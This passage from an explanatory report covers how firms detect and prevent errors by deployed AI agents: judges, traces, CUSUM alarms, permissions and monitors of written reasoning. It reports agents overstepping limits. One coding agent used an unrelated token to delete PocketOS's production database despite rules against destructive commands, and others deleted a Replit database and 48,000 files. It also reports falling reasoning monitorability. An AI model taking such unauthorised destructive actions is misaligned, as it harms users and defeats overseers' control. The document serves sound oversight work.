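The corrected rate is more precise than the 5% that people found, which the firm could have reported without using the judge. Suppose that, in the sample, the judge caught 30 of the 50 real errors and wrongly flagged 2 good outputs. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.9 points for the corrected rate, compared with about 1.4 points for the human sample alone. Without the judge, people would have to grade roughly 2,200 outputs to get the same precision.

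*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) reports a larger saving in a related use. Its procedure tests an AI system until the estimated probability of failures not yet seen is low enough. In an experiment on coding sessions, the procedure needed an average of 896 human-grade labels when a model did most of the labelling and audits corrected it, compared with 3,045 when every label was perfect, but it had to examine more sessions before stopping.

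The procedure also requires that every real failure have some chance of being audited, so people can't check only the outputs that the judge flagged. They would find its false alarms but none of the errors it missed.

Correcting the error rate doesn't identify the individual errors. If the judge performs on all 100,000 outputs as it did on the sample, about 2,800 of its 3,000 flags are right, and some 2,000 wrong outputs are among the 97,000 it passed, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. Checking all 97,000 at five minutes each would take one reviewer more than four years of full-time work. The rate may be all an insurer needs to set a premium, but it doesn't help a customer whose refund was wrong, because someone has to find her case to correct it.

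The correction also depends on how accurately people grade the sample. They can determine whether a refund followed the policy, but they can only judge whether a loan decision looks sensible. If all the bankers grading the loans underestimate a coming recession, the corrected rate will be too low as well. The measured bias may also be out of date within a few months.

### The supply of reviewers

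Both the audits and the final decisions need people who can recognise a right answer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happened to such people at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

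Developers started using AI tools at different times. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced the whole company at once. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

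The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews, which He and colleagues define as those in which a person wrote a comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%. These review figures are company-wide trends, and He and colleagues don't claim to have isolated their cause.

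If the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and 21% of them received a substantive human review, the number of such reviews rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The number of pull requests without a substantive human review roughly quadrupled.

This supports the view that human judgment is scarcer than records, because a pull request already shows every line that changed. But the reviewers may have lacked only time, not the knowledge to judge the code. If so, a tool that took them straight to the doubtful lines would help, as supporters of observability would predict.

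It is also unclear whether the thinner review did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days. Automated review may have been good enough. But He and colleagues call these measures "short-horizon proxies" that miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Some software faults take longer than two weeks to appear. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see a smaller surge.

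Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues already reported difficulty finding qualified experts and training existing staff, which limits how far hiring more reviewers can help. Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage to worsen as agents take over the routine work that trains juniors, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". A firm that gives this work to agents saves the junior's salary now but has fewer people able to check its agents ten years later. Individual firms have little reason to prevent this, because a junior they train can leave for a competitor.

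The mechanism is plausible, but it is a prediction about careers that have barely begun. The evidence from the software company is only indirect. Its engineers' gains in output were broadly similar across levels of seniority, but the number of changes a junior engineer ships doesn't show whether she is learning to judge them.

Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI could also train people faster by giving them simulated cases to practise on. A trainee loan officer might judge 500 applications in a month instead of waiting years to see how her own loans turned out. But she would learn little unless somebody could tell her which of her 500 decisions were right. The bank needs old applications with known outcomes to do that, so the traces it stores today could become good training material once the loans have been repaid or have defaulted.

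## The case for preventing errors instead of detecting them

Even a firm that knows the right answer may learn of an error too late to act on it. An agent can send a payment or delete a file within a second, and some of these actions cannot be undone. Supporters of prevention conclude that firms should focus on controls that apply before the agent acts.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues for prevention because agents propose actions faster than people can approve or audit them, so an agent can act before anyone has decided whether it should. Observability tools record the effects but cannot stop them, and Fatmi writes that "delayed detection does not constitute prevention". The paper comes from Faramesh Labs and describes a control system of the same name, so it is partly a case for a product. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) similarly calls observability tools "inherently retrospective"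 because they collect data for later inspection and do not change what the agent does during the run.

Robert Hommes favours better observability, but he concedes part of the case for prevention in The Next Web's *AI agent reliability requires a new model of observability*. Many firms watch spending or transaction volumes for signs of trouble. By the time an error shows up in those figures, he says, "you are already too late".

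### The race against irreversible harm

Detection prevents a loss only if:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the retailer's bank can cancel a card refund for up to an hour after the agent issues it. If an employee notices a wrong refund after 40 minutes and needs 10 minutes to cancel it, the retailer keeps its money. If she needs 30 minutes, she is too late, and the retailer loses as much as if she had noticed a week later.

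The condition applies to each action separately. Noticing the outdated returns policy on day 5 instead of day 11 would not have recovered the refunds already paid, but it would have prevented six more days of them. The case for prevention is therefore stronger when a single action can do most of the damage than when damage builds up from many small errors.

In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which they ran 32 tasks, such as updating an order after a refund request, three times each. They planted a mistake in 72 of the 96 runs, for example by making the agent skip the policy check. Every update left a permanent entry in an audit record, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it later but could not erase the record of the change.

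With no intervention, half the runs included an unsafe action. Repairing the work after a run had ended raised the share of correct final results from 25% to 99%, but half the runs were still unsafe. A monitor that watched each run and interrupted it reduced the number of unsafe runs from 48 to 12. In those 12, the harmful action was already irreversible by the monitor's next check, even though the monitor caught all 72 planted mistakes without a false alarm. A monitor is unlikely to be that accurate in ordinary use.

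### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the events in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also gave permission to delete production data. One command removed the volume and the backups inside it, which took nine seconds according to Crane.

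Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive. The newest backup he could find was three months old, so on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Nobody at PocketOS knew at the time that the data loss was reversible, and recovering the data could not undo the disruption on Saturday.

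| Harm | Time to detect | Time to respond | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the volume | Up to 10 minutes | – | 9 seconds | Too late |
| Missing bookings on Saturday | Up to 10 minutes | Over 2 days | The next morning | Too late |
| Permanent loss of the data | Up to 10 minutes | Over 2 days | None, thanks to the offsite backups | Avoided |

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read an alert and stop it. Detection was fast enough for Saturday's bookings, but the response was too slow. Better observability would have shortened the incident, which lasted more than two days, by ten minutes at most.

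Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, although PC Gamer also quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. That list is more text from the same model and may not explain why the agent acted, but the rules clearly failed to stop it. Fortune had reported a similar case in July 2025, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that other software has to enforce the limits.

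Even when an agent does harm quickly, there can be time to intervene. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, a user who stopped it after 20 seconds would have saved about four fifths of them.

### Controls that work before the action

Narrow permissions are the simplest control. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent tried to do. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also wanted tokens limited by type of operation. A token limited to the right project might still have been able to delete that project's database.

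Sandboxing confines an agent to an isolated environment so that its mistakes cannot affect anything outside it. The staging environment should have protected PocketOS this way, but the agent could access a key to the production system from inside it.

A dry run shows what a command would change without changing anything. Railway's dashboard does something similar by collecting proposed changes and displaying them for review before they take effect. The PocketOS agent used a different interface, which executed its command immediately.

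Firms can also make an agent wait for a person's approval before it takes a consequential action. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would probably have worked at PocketOS, because anyone asked to approve deleting the live database would have refused. It might not have helped the retailer, because an employee who saw a request to refund €48 for an unopened kettle could easily have approved it without counting the days since the purchase.

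A staged release, in which a firm gives a new version to a few users before everyone else, limits the damage from an error, though the firm still has to find the error. If the outdated policy would have caused 300 wrong refunds, releasing the new search index to only 5% of customers would have cut that to about 15. But if nobody noticed the fault during the trial, the retailer would release the index to everyone, and 15 wrong refunds are harder to spot than 300.

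The last control is a conservative default, which a system uses when nobody can check an output. The refund agent might hold a payment and pass the case to an employee whenever its search returns two versions of the returns policy. Fatmi's system compares every proposed action with written rules, then permits it, refuses it or holds it for a person. If the check itself breaks down, the system defaults to refusing or holding the action, as it did in all 200 of Fatmi's tests of this case.

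Fatmi deliberately does not address whether the rules are good. A rule that allowed refunds up to €100 would have let the kettle refund through. A rule that compared the purchase date with the current policy would have stopped it, but the retailer would have had to write that rule beforehand, so prevention also depends on someone knowing the right answer. Stopping the agent is also not always safe. A customer can wait a weekend for a €48 refund, but a hospital may run short of medicine by Sunday if its agent stops ordering it.

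### The price of checking first

If each check takes 3 seconds, checking every step of an agent's 200-step task adds 10 minutes. The kettle refund, which has six steps and takes six seconds, would take 24 seconds. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each of the 200 steps would spend an hour and 40 minutes on one task, and might well do the work faster herself.

Checks against fixed rules are far quicker and cheaper than checks that need judgment from a person or another model. In Fatmi's tests, on a single workstation with an artificial workload, the median check took 2.24 milliseconds. At that speed, 200 checks add less than half a second.

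Firms can reduce that cost by examining only doubtful cases closely. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic did this with the classifiers that screen its models' outputs for policy violations. A light check now covers all traffic, and a more expensive one examines only what the light check flags. This cut the extra computing cost from 23% to about 1%. Cursor, whose product deleted the PocketOS data, describes a similar arrangement for its agent. Sandboxing and lists of allowed commands already cover many of the agent's commands, so a model reviews only a small share.

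However, a model can give different verdicts on the same case. Cursor tested its reviewing model repeatedly on the same cases and looked for ones where the verdict changed, such as a command that the model allowed six times and blocked four times. A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, which is one reason to prefer it for the most dangerous actions.

### How often agents act irreversibly

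Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a 200-step task would contain between one and two of them. Checking only those would add about 5 seconds to the task instead of 10 minutes. Prevention therefore seems to add little delay, provided that the firm can tell in advance which actions are irreversible.

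It can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified each call by reading it in context, but a call doesn't always show whether someone can reverse it. At the time of the PocketOS incident, a user who deleted a Railway volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API was immediate. Anthropic's sample also covers only one provider, may include tests, and draws nearly half its calls from software engineering. The share of irreversible actions may be much higher among agents that deal with customers or move money.

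The 73% figure is probably too high. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats such estimates as upper bounds. Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex.

People can stay involved without approving each action. Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks for approval before acting. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, with a median of about 45 seconds. Anthropic infers that people move from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and argues that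 requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

This seems right for most coding work, where the user can test the result and undo a bad edit. It doesn't help with a nine-second deletion, because a user who watches and interrupts is relying on detection and has to notice the error and act within those nine seconds. Anthropic also points out that the agent can stop itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Such pauses can prevent harm, but only when the model detects its own uncertainty, and the PocketOS agent guessed instead of asking.

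### Failures that nobody foresaw

Srikumar and Nguyen object that restrictions stop only predicted failures. This objection is strong against lists of forbidden actions, since nobody can list every way an agent might do harm. It is weaker against lists of permitted actions, because a token that can only manage domains blocks every kind of deletion, including kinds its creator never imagined.

A short list of permitted actions also makes an agent less useful, because firms use agents partly for work whose steps they cannot specify in advance. And an agent can still do harm within its permissions. The refund agent needed permission to issue refunds, and it issued them wrongly because it had read the wrong policy.

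The people who set the constraints may also misunderstand them. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. An inventory of the permissions of each company token might have revealed the danger before any agent used the token, whereas a trace of the agent's work would have revealed it only afterwards.

### Undo as extra time for detection

The non-profit Partnership on AI treats preventing and detecting errors as layers of the same defence. It says in its framework that the need for reliable, real-time controls rises with the stakes of an agent's actions, the difficulty of reversing them, and the range of tools and memory the agent has. A firm can lower that need by making more actions reversible, which also gives it more time to detect errors.

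Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has delayed deletions made through its API by 48 hours, and the customer can cancel them at any point during that time. Abdelwahab sums up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Under the new rule, Crane's ten minutes would have been well within the deadline. The change also shortens the response, because he could have restored the database himself instead of waiting more than two days for Railway.

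Software can save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state, and restore one after an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined how much this would help in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Claude annotated the runs. Most were research tasks, such as answering difficult questions, so the proportions may differ for agents that handle refunds.

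Restoring an agent also does not undo its effects on the outside world. If a refund agent pays a customer and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it may pay the customer again. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request an identifier, so the payment system can recognise a repeat. But as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out, an agent writes its request afresh each time, and the new version may differ enough that the identifiers no longer match. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly lists questions to ask before deploying an agent, including whether the agent itself or something outside it should repair the damage. The risk of paying twice is a good reason to keep both the record of completed payments and the job of reversing them outside the agent.

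Undo is also useless until someone notices the error. In 72% of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Railway's 48-hour undo window would have been long enough for Crane, who noticed the missing database almost at once. The retailer took eleven days to notice its wrong refunds, so a 48-hour window would have closed long before then.

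## What can be measured in a running agent, and which errors it reveals

The retailer had evidence of its wrong refunds on the first day, but nobody compared the policy page in its records with the current policy. Firms can measure a running agent at several layers, from the state of the software to what happens to the customer weeks later, and each layer reveals different errors. The times below are rough guesses for the refund agent and assume that a person or program checks each record as soon as it exists.

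| Layer | What the firm records | An error it reveals | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service health and cost | Response times, failed requests, cost per run | The agent repeats the same search all night | Minutes | A wrong refund |
| Steps and tool calls | Order, name, duration and result code of each step | The agent pays without looking up the order | Seconds | Correct steps based on a wrong fact |
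| Inputs and retrieved documents | The customer's message, the order, the policy page | The agent reads last year's policy | Seconds, if a program compares the page with the current policy | False information from the customer |
| Versions of model, prompt and policy | The version in use on each run | Wrong refunds begin with Monday's index update | Once someone suspects a fault | Whether a change did any harm |
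| Permissions used | The credential behind each tool call | The agent uses a key meant for another system | Seconds | Harm the agent does within its permissions |
| Output quality | A score from a rule, a model judge or a person | The reply promises a refund that the policy forbids | Seconds for software, days for people | Errors the grader can't recognise |
| Changes in outside systems | Entries in the payment and order systems | The agent reports a refund it never paid, or pays twice | Minutes to a day | A payment that went through but was never due |
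| Later outcomes | Complaints, reversals, disputed charges | The agent refused a customer who was entitled to a refund | Days to weeks | Errors in the customer's favour |

The service, steps, permissions and payment would all have looked normal for the kettle refund. Only the record of the retrieved policy page could have exposed the error within seconds.

Complaints are a poor way to detect this fault, because a customer who receives €48 she isn't owed has little reason to report it. A firm that relies on complaints will tend to learn about mistakes that cost its customers money sooner than it learns about those that cost the firm money.

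Version records mainly help after someone has noticed a problem. If every run recorded the version of the search index, the engineer could sort the refunds by version on day 11 and see that the wrong ones began with Monday's update. That would save most of the day she spent finding the cause, but it would not shorten the eleven days before that.

Entries in outside systems are valuable because the agent doesn't write them. Comparing the agent's reports with the payment system would catch many false reports of success, though not the kettle refund.

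### The kettle refund as a trace

OpenTelemetry publishes standard names, called semantic conventions, for the fields in an agent's records. Its *Gen AI* list covers models, tools, documents and evaluations. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one span for the whole run contains a span for each model call and each tool call. The kettle refund might look like this, with invented values.

| Span | Basic fields | Content, if the retailer records it |
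|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` (the whole run) | `gen_ai.agent.name`: refund-agent; `gen_ai.agent.version`: 2.4 | – |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 900; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: tool_calls | `gen_ai.input.messages`: the customer's request |
| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name`: get_order | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: kettle, €48, bought 40 days ago |
| `retrieval` | `gen_ai.data_source.id`: policy-index | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`: returns-policy, score 0.93 |
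| `chat` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 2,100; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: tool_calls | `gen_ai.input.messages`: now includes last year's policy |
| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name`: send_refund | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: €48 |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: 80; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: stop | `gen_ai.output.messages`: the polite reply |

A `chat` span is a call to the model, and tokens are the units of text that the model reads and writes. The finish reason shows why the model stopped. Here it stopped twice to use tools and once because it had finished.

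The basic fields would look the same if the refund had been correct. Only the fields in the content column could expose the error. According to OpenTelemetry, software leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default because they can contain sensitive data. The engineer found the old page on day 12 only because the retailer had chosen to record content.

Even then, the evidence could be incomplete. The conventions specify at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If the index gives both years' policies the identifier "returns-policy", the identifier can't distinguish them. The text of the old policy appears in the input to the second model call, but OpenTelemetry lets software shorten long messages, and the sentence about 60 days might be cut.

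The retailer can avoid much of this trouble, without storing customers' messages, by adding three custom fields to every refund record: the age of the order, the amount and the policy version. OpenTelemetry's list of generative-AI fields doesn't include the policy version or the permissions behind a tool call. Practitioners at the CNCF also recommend keeping a permanent record of every tool call, with sensitive data removed before storage, because an audit trail containing passwords would itself be a security risk.

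A trace shows what the model received, but not which parts the model used. Wang and colleagues point out that language models can overlook information in the middle of a long input. If the search had returned both policies and the agent had followed the old one, a program that checked only whether the trace contained the correct policy would miss the error.

Some runs leave no trace. Firms often keep only a sample, which the software may choose when a run begins. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends setting some fields at that point because they can affect sampling. These fields cover the operation, provider, model and server but not the result, so the software can't favour unusual refunds unless it waits until the run ends. The CNCF practitioners also send traces in the background so that the agent never has to wait. If the trace store fails,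 the agent continues to pay refunds but the firm loses the records. The payment system is therefore a better place to count refunds than the trace store.

The field names are not yet final. In a version of the agent conventions from before June 2026, OpenTelemetry gave every `gen_ai` field the status "Development". The only fields it marked as stable were the server's address and port and the error type, which is empty in a silent failure. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved the generative-AI conventions into a separate repository in June. The status column in OpenTelemetry's main list now says only that each field has moved. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository had made no official release by 21 August and still marked the fields as Development in October.

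OpenTelemetry has already replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alarm that depends on the old name could stop working after a software update without producing an error.

### Six kinds of monitoring

The six categories of monitoring that Rao and colleagues set out for NIST help check what such a trace leaves out. Operational monitoring is the easiest, because the basic fields include response times and failed calls. For functionality monitoring, the retailer needs the content of the trace and a copy of the right policy to compare it with.

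Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system. The trace contains the agent's reply but doesn't show whether the customer understood it, or whether the employees who handle difficult cases have stopped questioning the agent's suggestions. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

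Security monitoring looks for weaknesses that attackers could exploit. A trace that includes message content might show a message meant to trick the agent into paying, but a weakness that nobody has exploited yet doesn't appear in any trace. Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws and standards. If the kettle had been faulty, refusing a refund on day 40 could have followed the retailer's policy but broken consumer law, and a monitor that checked only the policy would not have flagged the refusal.

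The last category, large-scale impacts, covers widespread effects on people. For example, the retailer's agent might refuse refunds more often to customers who write in poor English. Each refusal might look reasonable by itself. Detecting the pattern would require comparing thousands of runs, using customer information that the retailer may not have or may not be allowed to use.

Traces also cover only the agents a firm knows about. Rao and colleagues note that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record to monitor.

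### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is a fixed rule that software applies to every record. CNCF practitioners raise an alert when one session costs more than a set multiple of that agent's recent average. If a refund agent's sessions have recently averaged 2 cents and the multiple is five, any session above 10 cents triggers an alert. The practitioners also limit the number of steps and block identical consecutive tool calls, because an agent in a tight loop can spend its budget before an alert arrives.

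These rules work on faults that quickly produce unusual counts. Two examples from Wang and colleagues' classification of agent faults are message storms, in which agents flood each other with messages, and endless chains of delegation. The classification also includes agents that stop too early, which are harder to catch because the run costs little and its trace is short and contains no errors.

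*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) distinguishes explicit signs of failure from implicit ones. Timeouts, rejected logins and malformed data are explicit, and fixed rules handle them well. Implicit signs include contradictory evidence, a lack of progress and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. A rule can count repeated actions, but recognising an unsupported conclusion usually requires some understanding of the text.

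A business rule, such as one that flags every refund on an order more than 30 days old, can catch a silent failure. But this rule would also flag legitimate refunds for faulty goods, and someone would have to update it whenever the policy changed. A monitoring company can sell the same loop detector to every customer, but it would need to know each retailer's return period to write a refund rule. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues complained that general monitoring tools are hard to build because each use case calculates its metrics differently.

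### Adding up small changes

Some faults show only as a small shift in a number that varies anyway. Suppose the refund agent normally refuses about 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 20. The old policy makes it approve about 25 requests a day that it should refuse, so refusals drop to about 75, which is low but not remarkable for a single day. An alarm set three standard deviations below the mean, at 40 refusals, would rarely go off.

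A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the daily shortfalls:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + (100 − refusals today) − 10)

The 10 is an allowance for ordinary variation. On a normal day it lowers the running total S, which can't fall below zero. When refusals stay low for several days, S rises, and an alarm goes off when it passes a threshold, here 80.

| Day | Refusals | Shortfall minus 10 | Running total |
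|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the update | 104 | −14 | 0 |
| Day 0 | 82 | 8 | 8 |
| Day 1 | 71 | 19 | 27 |
| Day 2 | 90 | 0 | 27 |
| Day 3 | 66 | 24 | 51 |
| Day 4 | 79 | 11 | 62 |
| Day 5 | 68 | 22 | 84 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on day 5, six days before the bookkeeper noticed. If daily refusals are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings detect a drop of 25 after about six days on average and give a false alarm roughly once a year. Halving the threshold to 40 would cut the average delay to three to four days but cause a false alarm every five or six weeks. Real refund requests rise and fall with weekdays and sales, so the retailer would have to compare each Monday with other Mondays.

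Smaller faults take much longer to find. If the old policy caused only 5 wrong refunds a day, the drop would be smaller than the allowance, and the alarm would take about eleven weeks on average to go off. By then the agent would have paid more than 350 wrong refunds, compared with about 150 for the larger fault.

The choice of metric matters as much as the detection method. Refusals are a good signal here, but an engineer who didn't know what fault to expect might have monitored total refunds instead. An agent that issues 10,000 refunds a week issues about 1,430 a day, and that figure varies by about 38 by chance. CUSUM would take more than two weeks on average to detect an extra 25 refunds a day, so the bookkeeper would probably have noticed first.

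CUSUM also detects change rather than error. A fall in refusals may only mean that customers are returning their purchases sooner. And if the retailer had launched its agent with the old policy, 75 refusals a day would have been normal from the start, so the error would not have raised the total.

### Model judges that read the whole trace

A language model used as a judge can read the text that rules and counts don't cover. Software turns the trace into a document and gives it to the model with instructions about what to look for. The model returns a verdict, which can be recorded in OpenTelemetry's fields for the name of the test, the score, a label such as "pass" or "fail" and a written explanation. The label is necessary because a score of 1 may be good in one system and bad in another.

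For the kettle refund, the verdict would depend on what information the judge was given. With only the trace, it would probably pass the run, because the trace shows a policy that allows 60 days and an order that is 40 days old. If the judge also had this year's policy from a separate source, it could see the contradiction. A more capable judge without the current policy would have little chance of catching the mistake, so the retailer should supply that policy before paying for a better model.

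Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested checks of this kind on 100 tasks with simulated tools and planted faults. Their system tries to identify the type of failure and choose a matching repair. It might retry after a timeout but fetch fresh evidence when a document is out of date. Retrying would not have helped the retailer, because the policy search would have returned the same old page. The system completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for one that only retried. When each was limited to a single repair attempt, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%.

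In a separate test with plausible but wrong results, adding a verification step eliminated silent failures. The test probably overstates how well the method works, because the experimenters chose both the faults and the checks, while a retailer rarely knows in advance which document will be wrong.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal define the silent failure rate as the share of completed outputs that were wrong and went undetected. They could calculate it because they had planted the faults and knew the right answers. The retailer can't calculate it from its telemetry, because the errors it needs to count are the ones its monitors missed. It would again need people to grade a random sample.

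### Finding the faulty step

Once someone knows that a run went wrong, an engineer has to find where, which Wang and colleagues call root cause localization. An engineer can read through a six-step refund in a few minutes, but an agent that works on a program for hours may leave hundreds of steps. A model that could point to the faulty step would save a lot of reading.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest step at which a correction would have let the run succeed. Models given the logs identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in at most 14.2%.

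*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the errors in 148 traces of agents that answered research questions or fixed software. Human annotators found 841 errors in these traces. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11% at identifying both the type and location of each error. The researchers worked at Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

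The scores in both tests come from models that are more than a year old. Current models would probably do better, but we can't infer how much better from progress on other tasks. The tests also start from runs that contain errors. In ordinary use, a judge also has to read thousands of correct runs, so false alarms matter more than they do in either test.

Even a model with a perfect score wouldn't always find the cause. Wang and colleagues describe Who&When as based on the assumption that faults arise mainly at specific steps during a run, and argue that faults can also begin before the run or become apparent only after it. A model that read the kettle trace could correctly point to the policy search, but the cause was the index update five hours earlier, which is in the retailer's deployment records, not the trace.

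A judge can be useful without identifying the exact step where an error occurred. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the record often contains evidence that contradicts an error before the run fails. It may be enough to stop the run and show a person the two conflicting pieces of evidence.

### Written reasoning as a signal

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that text where the provider makes it available. The reasoning can suggest which of the available facts led to a decision when the rest of the trace doesn't show this. If the refund agent writes that the policy allows 60 days and the customer is therefore entitled to a refund, a reviewer can see the mistake without comparing the order with the policy page. Reasoning can also reveal a plan, such as skipping a check to save time, before the agent acts on it.

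In the kettle case, the agent's reasoning would have been sensible because it applied the policy it had, so a judge looking for suspicious intentions would have passed it. The written reasoning may also be incomplete or may not reflect what led the model to its answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* quotes researchers who find early results on monitoring such reasoning promising but want more work on how to build the monitors.

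Reasoning may also become less useful to monitor as models change. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A firm that relies on reasoning should therefore retest its monitor whenever it changes models. It still needs records of tool calls and payments, which don't depend on how the model describes its actions.

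Standard telemetry may record only how much a model reasons. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens a model uses, which can show that an agent is struggling with a task but not why.

### What firms measure in practice

Most of these methods are available today, but many firms still depend on people to judge an agent's work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study, surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in detail. It found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and that 68% used agents that take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Short runs are easier to review and give an agent less chance to go far off course, so firms may be limiting steps because their monitoring is poor. Agents now often work for much longer than they did at the time of the survey.

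A more recent survey by Splunk covered 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Splunk sells observability tools, so it benefits if firms feel they have too few. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* that 62% frequently use agents to find out why their systems have broken, but 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output. These teams' agents often produce a diagnosis that someone can test by applying the fix. Quality is probably no easier to measure for agents that write advice or decide on refunds.

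In the survey, 85% of respondents said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it. The second figure is probably too high, because the survey asked people for their opinion of their own tools and didn't test those tools on known errors. A team may never learn of the invented answers it misses, so it can easily believe that its monitoring is reliable.

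Pogorelec also reports that about half of respondents said their observability tools weren't built to monitor AI, and that 38% said their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible for an agent that misbehaves. It might be the team that built the model, the infrastructure team or the security team. Better tools won't settle that question. If CUSUM raises an alarm on day 5 and each team assumes another will deal with it, the agent will keep paying wrong refunds until the bookkeeper calls on day 11.

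## How long errors in deployed agents have gone unnoticed

The eleven-day delay in the retailer example is invented. In the real cases with published dates, the delay ranges from about two hours to almost eight weeks. In most of these cases, someone saw a sign of trouble earlier but took it for ordinary noise or judged it harmless.

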